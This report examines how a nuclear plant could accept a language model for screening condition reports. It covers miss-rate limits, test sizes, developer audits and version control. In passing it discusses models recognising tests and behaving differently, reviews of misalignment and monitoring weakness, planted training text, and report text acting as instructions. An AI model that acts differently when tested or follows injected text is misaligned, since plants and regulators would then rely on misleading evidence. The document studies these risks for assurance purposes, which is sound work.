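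The last row is a dependability characteristic, of the kind EPRI introduced for digital equipment. The first row covers the model's weights, the instructions that accompany each report and the settings that can introduce randomness, because a language model's answer depends on all three. The limit on false flags is lenient. Ten per cent of the 9,600 reports that need no flag is 960, so engineers would read about 1,360 flagged reports a year, less than a seventh of what they read now, and about 70% of those would be false alarms.

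Fixing the model's version may make it less useful over time. Edward Chen, a member of the public who commented on the NRC's AI plan, warned that a locked model is bound to become irrelevant as the plant around it changes. The NRC disagreed that this always happens but accepted that performance could decline. Here the likely causes are ordinary changes, such as a new reporting form or a new type of breaker, which the plant would have to treat as changes in the conditions of use.

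### Whose threshold?

The plant will be tempted to raise the 1% limit once it sees the model's results. If the best available model misses 2% of reports, someone will point out that engineers miss reports too. Ian Davis of the reactor developer X-energy made this argument in general terms to the NRC when he asked for ways to measure the trustworthiness of both the human and the AI before choosing between them.

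In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue that AI developers have lowered the level of safety people expect by replacing established safety methods with loosely defined alternatives. In their view, foundation models, which are large models that serve as a base for many uses, must meet the risk thresholds that already apply to safety-critical and defence systems. Their main subject is military AI, but the argument fits dedication well, because an acceptance criterion copied from the product's own performance can't reject the product.

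If engineers miss 3% of the 20 serious reports, the plant already has about 27 days of unnoticed outage a year. Replacing them with a model that misses 2% would reduce this to 18 days. The plant could get at least the same reduction by keeping the engineers and adding the model as a second reader, because the two together can't miss more reports than the model alone, even if they tend to miss the same ones. But it would then lose the labour saving, which was probably the reason for buying the model.

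### Does training put the model outside Part 21?

Part 21 excludes an item from dedication if nobody can verify one of its critical characteristics. A language model gets its abilities from training, much as steel gets its strength from heat treatment. The plant can't see those abilities by looking at the weights, and no inspector can watch the training because it finishes before the plant buys the model. On this view, a language model is like the heat-treated parts that plants could not fully dedicate after delivery.

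The comparison partly fails because the necessary test destroys those parts, whereas a plant can run a model on thousands of old reports and still use it afterwards. The exclusion applies only to critical characteristics, and the plant can check most of the characteristics in the table on the finished model without understanding how training produced it.

The developer's records are harder to do without, because they can show whether the old reports, or public accounts of the same events, were in the training data. If they were, the model may do better on those reports than on new ones. Al Rashdan and colleagues warn about this kind of overlap, which makes test results look too good. If the developer will not disclose what it trained on, the plant can rule out overlap only by testing on reports written after training ended. Downloadable weights make it easier to keep the model's version fixed,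 but they do not necessarily come with these records.

Eligibility also depends on how reliable the model must be for the function. A plant can realistically collect enough reports to test for a miss rate of 1%, but not one in a million. The same model could therefore be eligible for reading condition reports but not for a task in which a single error might disable a safety system. The exclusion probably does not apply in this case if the developer cooperates.

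### Is there anything to verify it against?

A relay comes with a drawing and a rated voltage, but a general-purpose model has no comparable statement of correct behaviour. Adelard makes this complaint about AI applications in general. Without such a statement, a dedicating entity seems to have nothing to check.

However, dedication needs a specification of the safety function, which the plant writes, rather than a complete specification of the product. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes the same division. Safety engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use, which the paper calls downstream safety. Work on the most advanced AI models usually concerns upstream safety, meaning properties that don't depend on an application, such as whether a model can evade human control. Dedication is a downstream method. A developer's upstream finding,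 such as that its model refuses to help build weapons, has little bearing on whether the model detects a failing relay.

The plant's own specification can still be vague. Two experienced engineers may disagree about whether a condition "may affect" safety-related equipment. If they disagree about 5% of reports, the answer key is too uncertain for a 1% limit on the model's errors to mean much. This is another reason to apply the limit to the 20 reports in which the equipment had actually lost its function, since a later test or repair can settle those cases. The plant's list of past failures will still be incomplete, because it leaves out faults that staff never followed up.

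A specification of the function also does not cover everything else the model can do. EPRI wants survey teams to look for unused features, and a language model has an enormous number of them. For example, it may treat a sentence in a report as an instruction. McDermid, Jia and Habli suggest that knowledge of a model's general capabilities and limits can inform the analysis of a particular use. This knowledge would help the engineer decide which unwanted behaviours to look for.

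### Relying less on the model

Classical assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of how critical components behave. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for AI. They propose surrounding the AI with simpler components that engineers can assure by conventional means, so that safety depends on the AI as little as possible.

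The condition-report case suits this approach. Using the plant's existing list of safety-related equipment, a short conventional program can send every report that carries a listed equipment number to an engineer, regardless of the model's output. Suppose this catches 18 of the 20 serious reports. The model is then needed only to catch the other two, in which the writer gave the wrong number or did not realise that the fault affected something else. The allowance of 0.22 missed failures a year now applies to two reports instead of 20, so the tolerable miss rate rises from about 1% to about 11%.

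These two reports are likely to be among the hardest, so the model may have difficulty achieving 11%. The engineers also have more to read. If 3,000 of the 10,000 reports carry a listed number, they read those plus roughly 700 others that the model flags, about 3,700 in all, compared with 1,360 if the plant relied on the model alone.

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that many systems can't have such simple guards. A self-driving car's guard, for example, may itself need AI to recognise other vehicles. The equipment list avoids that problem if the reporting form has a separate field for the number, because the program then only has to match it.

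## Testing, auditing and tracking an AI model as a safety component

The plant needs evidence that the model stays within its limit, whether it relies on the model for all 20 serious reports a year or only for the two that the equipment list can't catch. Old condition reports are the natural test material because engineers have already reviewed them, and later tests and repairs have often shown whether the equipment had really failed.

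### How many reports a test needs

Suppose the model misses a proportion p of serious reports. The chance that it catches all n reports in a test is (1 − p)ⁿ. The plant wants a test long enough that a model right at the limit would have only a 5% chance of getting through without a miss. This is what 95% confidence means here. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

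For a limit of 1%, n is 299. For small limits, n is close to 3 ÷ p, so a limit ten times stricter needs about ten times as many reports. The test also needs more reports if the plant wants to allow a miss.

The table treats the plant as a single reactor. The last row covers a stricter function that allows only one miss in 1,000, and assumes 100 relevant reports a year, five times as many as in this case.

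| Limit on misses | Reports needed, no miss | Reports needed, one miss | Relevant reports per reactor per year | Time to collect at one reactor, no miss | Time with 94 reactors pooled, no miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11%, only reports the equipment list can't catch | 26 | 42 | 2 | 13 years | 7 weeks |
| 1%, all serious reports | 299 | 473 | 20 | 15 years | 2 months |
| 0.1%, stricter function | 2,995 | About 4,740 | 100 | 30 years | 4 months |

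The equipment list saves little testing. It makes the limit about ten times looser but leaves a tenth as many reports to test on, so one reactor needs 13 years of records instead of 15. The separate 3% limit for each equipment type is even harder to meet, because each type needs 99 reports without a miss and some types rarely fail.

A good model can easily fail such a test. A model with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only about a 22% chance of getting through 299 reports without a miss. The plant may therefore want to allow a miss or two, but it has to decide that before the test starts. If it keeps rewriting the model's instructions until one version passes, it may accept a version that was just lucky. If ten versions are each right at the 1% limit and their misses are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. When the plant rewrites the instructions in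 response to a miss, it needs to test the new version on fresh reports.

### When the numbers mislead

The formula assumes that misses are independent, which condition reports can easily violate. If each fault prompts five reports, and the model either catches all five or misses all five, a set of 299 reports amounts to about 60 tests. That supports a miss-rate limit no tighter than about 5%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) covers estimates that don't assume independence, but the reports would still represent only about 60 faults under any statistical method.

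The test reports must also be representative of those the model will read in use. An archive contains only the failures that somebody eventually recognised, which are probably easier to spot than the ones everybody missed. It may underrepresent outages, or consist mostly of reports on a form the plant no longer uses. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

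Pooling records from all 94 US reactors shortens the wait to months, but only if their reports are alike. Suppose the model misses 0.1% of serious reports at 93 reactors and 20% at the last one, where staff use unusual abbreviations. The average miss rate is about 0.3%, well within the limit, despite the 20% rate at the last reactor. Each plant should therefore also test the model on its own reports. If the test includes 29 serious reports and the model catches them all, the plant can at least rule out a local miss rate above 10% with the same confidence.

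Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, specialists in software reliability, described the general limit of testing in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Without other evidence, a system that has run without failing has only about an even chance of running as long again without failing. Some aircraft controls must fail no more than once in a billion hours, and testing for that long would take more than 100,000 years. By the same reasoning, 299 reports without a miss give roughly even odds that the next 299 will also have none. Those 299 reports are enough to support a miss-rate limit of 1%, but for a limit of one in a million, even 94 reactors with 100 relevant reports each a year would need about 320 years of records.

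For conventional software, careful development can fill part of this gap. Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, start from the assessor's confidence that a program contains no relevant faults. If the assessor is justifiably 90% confident, the program has at least a 90% chance of never failing, however long it runs, and tests only need to address the 10% chance that it has such faults. This argument helps little with a language model, because nobody seriously expects one to read free text without ever making a mistake. Good development may improve the model, but the plant still has to measure how often it misses something.

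### What a survey of the developer can establish

Testing can't show the plant what the model was trained on, or how the developer controls versions and handles faults that customers report. A supplier survey is supposed to cover these. The closest existing practice to such a survey is probably the work that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has done with the developer Anthropic.

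For a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, interviewed an Anthropic staff member, and had ten business days of access to run its own tests. A nuclear auditor would recognise much of this process but would be less comfortable with Anthropic's right to review and edit METR's summary, although METR signed off on the final text.

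Outsiders with this kind of access can check whether a company's evidence supports its conclusion. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence and found the report's own evidence inadequate. In a dedication, a finding like that should stop acceptance until someone adds the other evidence to the record.

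In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR examined Anthropic's claim of low risk from misalignment, in which models pursue goals their developer did not intend. They worked only from the company's internal report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but they did not think the report could confidently rule misalignment out. The internal report included examples, missing from the public version, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence had suggested. A plant that relied on the public version would not have seen those examples.

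Access has since improved. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team now has access similar to an employee's, although the company still keeps some training and computing details from the public. Publication remains a problem. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

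Redaction matters less to a plant because it can sign a confidentiality agreement and doesn't need to publish anything. But the dedication record must let another qualified person reach the same conclusion, so the plant's auditors and the NRC would also need to see the evidence, not just a summary such as "reviewed and found satisfactory."

A survey team also depends on the developer to show it everything relevant. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI developers. The first matches the best current practice. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. The paper calls for auditors to have access to training processes, the inner workings of models, governance records and staff, in proportion to the assurance sought.

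In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that there is much to audit so far, because companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. This is a serious objection to auditing a developer's safety as a whole, but it has less force against a survey for one purchase, because the plant can write the claims itself. For example, a survey team can check records to verify the claim that "No condition reports from these plants entered the training data after this date."

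The remaining difficulty is getting the developer to agree. METR reviews a company's most serious risks, for which the company has promised to be publicly accountable, but a plant reading 10,000 condition reports a year is a tiny customer. Its best chance is probably to ask together with other plants, or to buy from a smaller firm that adapts models for nuclear use and has already negotiated access.

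### What an inspector could witness

The original training is over before the plant buys the model, but a developer can train it further (fine-tune it) on nuclear reports for a particular order. An inspector could attend the fine-tuning.

The plant could set three hold points. Before training starts, the inspector freezes the list of training data and searches it for the plant's test reports. When training ends, the inspector records a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that is calculated from the weights file and changes if anyone alters it. Then the developer runs the acceptance test on that file while the inspector watches.

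These steps would verify where the fine-tuned model came from and that the plant received the right file, but they would reveal little about what the model had learned. A welding inspector can reject a bad pass before the welder covers it with the next one, whereas a developer training a model mostly sees a measure of error falling. That measure can fall smoothly while the model learns to rely on the words "no safety impact". The plant still has to test the finished model to establish its ability.

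Fine-tuning also starts from a base model whose training nobody from the plant observed. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that commercial foundation models give attackers new ways to exploit the safety-critical systems that use them, and that AI differs from other software because of what a model learns from its data. If the plant can't examine the base model's training data, it can't rule out that someone inserted text to influence the model. Only the developer's records could help with this, so it has to be addressed in the survey.

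### Open-weight and hosted models

With an open-weight model, the plant downloads the weights and runs them itself. Every time the program starts, it can check that the hash of the weights matches that of the tested version. It can also run as many tests as it likes without showing the reports to anyone. But there may be no supplier who will accept a survey or promise to report faults.

A hosted model runs on the developer's computers or those of another provider. The customer sends in a report and receives an answer, but normally can't confirm which model produced it. A provider could switch to a cheaper model, or an attacker could alter the output. For safety-related use, this is a basic failure of identification, like buying unmarked relays from a dealer who may change brands.

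Cryptography may eventually solve that part of the problem. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to one set of weights and then prove that those weights produced each answer. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that the computing overhead is about 72 times that of ordinary operation, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

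The amount of computing would probably be manageable, though. On one high-end chip, FlashProve handles about 110 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. If each of the 10,000 reports takes 1,024 tokens, a year's proofs need about 26 hours of computing, and the plant can check each proof in about 17 seconds. The provider would still have to offer the proofs, and Anthropic does not guarantee that the paper, the formally checked protocol and the running code all match. A proof also shows only which model answered, so it would be valid even if the model missed a report.

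For this case, a local model with fixed weights is the better choice if some organisation will take responsibility for it. That organisation could be the developer or a third party that dedicates an open-weight model and sells it to plants.

### Why popularity is not a performance record

Almost none of the extensive experience with a widely used model counts, because the NRC requires a record to apply directly to the safety use. This rules out experience with drafting emails or writing code. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) likewise insist in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that the risk of a general-purpose model be judged as part of a wider system doing a specific task. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) states a similar view in its title.

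Ordinary use also hides omissions, the failure that matters most here. Someone who asks a chatbot for working code soon finds out if the code doesn't run, but when a model fails to flag a condition report, nothing alerts the user. Even years of use at nuclear plants would be poor evidence of reliability unless someone had counted the reports the model missed.

Plants could create a proper record by running the model alongside their engineers, who would continue to read every report. None of the reports could have been in the training data, and the model would process them under normal working conditions. At 20 serious reports per reactor each year, 94 reactors would supply 1,880 a year. The plants would have to use the same model version, instructions and settings, and wait for repairs or quarterly tests to show which reports were serious. They would save no labour in the meantime. This method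 is slow, but it seems to offer the most convincing evidence a plant could get.

### Keeping the acceptance valid

A second copy of the weights with the same hash is like-for-like if the instructions, settings and supporting software are also the same. An updated model is a new item, and the plant should repeat the full acceptance test. EPRI advises obtaining a written description of each change, which works for conventional software, where an engineer may be able to retest only the parts that changed. An update to a language model can change billions of weights at once, and a release note such as "improved reasoning" doesn't show which reports the model will now miss.

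The plant can reuse the old test reports if it has kept them secret and hasn't adjusted the model to suit them. Keeping them secret is easier with a local model. With a hosted model, the plant has already sent the reports to the provider, so it needs a contract that keeps them out of future training.

Even smaller changes, such as a new graphics chip or software library, can alter the rounding in the model's calculations, which may occasionally change an answer. The plant can rerun the old test reports and compare the outputs one by one. If any flag changes, an engineer has to evaluate the difference.

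Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the model, the software around it and users' behaviour change. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to expire if any of them stops being true. Freezing a local model removes one source of change, but a new reporting form could still invalidate the test.

Spot checks will rarely reveal that the model has started missing serious reports. Suppose it deteriorates until it misses 10% of them, ten times the limit. It then misses two a year, among more than 8,600 reports that it doesn't flag. If engineers read a random 5% of the unflagged reports, they will find one of the misses about once in ten years. A better method is to work backwards from failures. Whenever a test or repair finds that equipment has lost its safety function, staff search for earlier reports about it and check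 whether the model flagged them.

The provider of a hosted model may also retire the version that the plant accepted. The plant then needs a new dedication before it can use the replacement, and collecting fresh evidence may take longer than the notice period. If it does, engineers must go back to reading every report, about 27 a day, until the new dedication is complete. The acceptance criteria already require this whenever the model stops working, but the fallback works only if the plant still employs enough people who can do it.

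### Who has to report a defect

Suppose the developer discovers that its model misses reports about a certain kind of relay. As with the bad relay springs, Part 21 doesn't require the developer to tell anyone, and the dedicating entity has the duty to evaluate and report.

A relay that picks up at 95 V instead of 90 V deviates from its specification, but it is less obvious what counts as a deviation for a language model. If the purchase requirements set a 1% limit on misses, a single missed report does not necessarily violate them. A tendency to miss every report about one relay would violate them if they also include the 3% limit for each equipment type. The plant should therefore include that limit in its purchase documents and investigate every serious miss for a pattern.

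AI incident-reporting law does little to close the gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. It requires faster reporting than Part 21 but covers very different events.

| | Part 21, for a dedicated item | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Dedicating entity | Developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations |
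| What triggers a report | Defect that could create a substantial safety hazard | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from loss of control or from stolen or altered weights; some cases in which a model deceives its developer |
| Who receives it | NRC | California Office of Emergency Services; another suitable authority if danger is imminent |
| Time allowed | Up to about 69 days from discovery to first notification | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

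The relay problem would not qualify under SB 53, since nobody has died or been injured and the model has not escaped control. Even a reactor accident that began with a missed report would probably fall outside the law. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades control, but not one that makes ordinary errors in a safety task. The law also doesn't require the developer to warn its customers.

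As with the relay, the plant has to get that warning by contract. The contract should also cover faults that other customers find and stay in force after the developer stops selling the accepted version. If the plant downloads open weights without a contract, it will have to look for faults itself or pay a third-party dedicator to do so.
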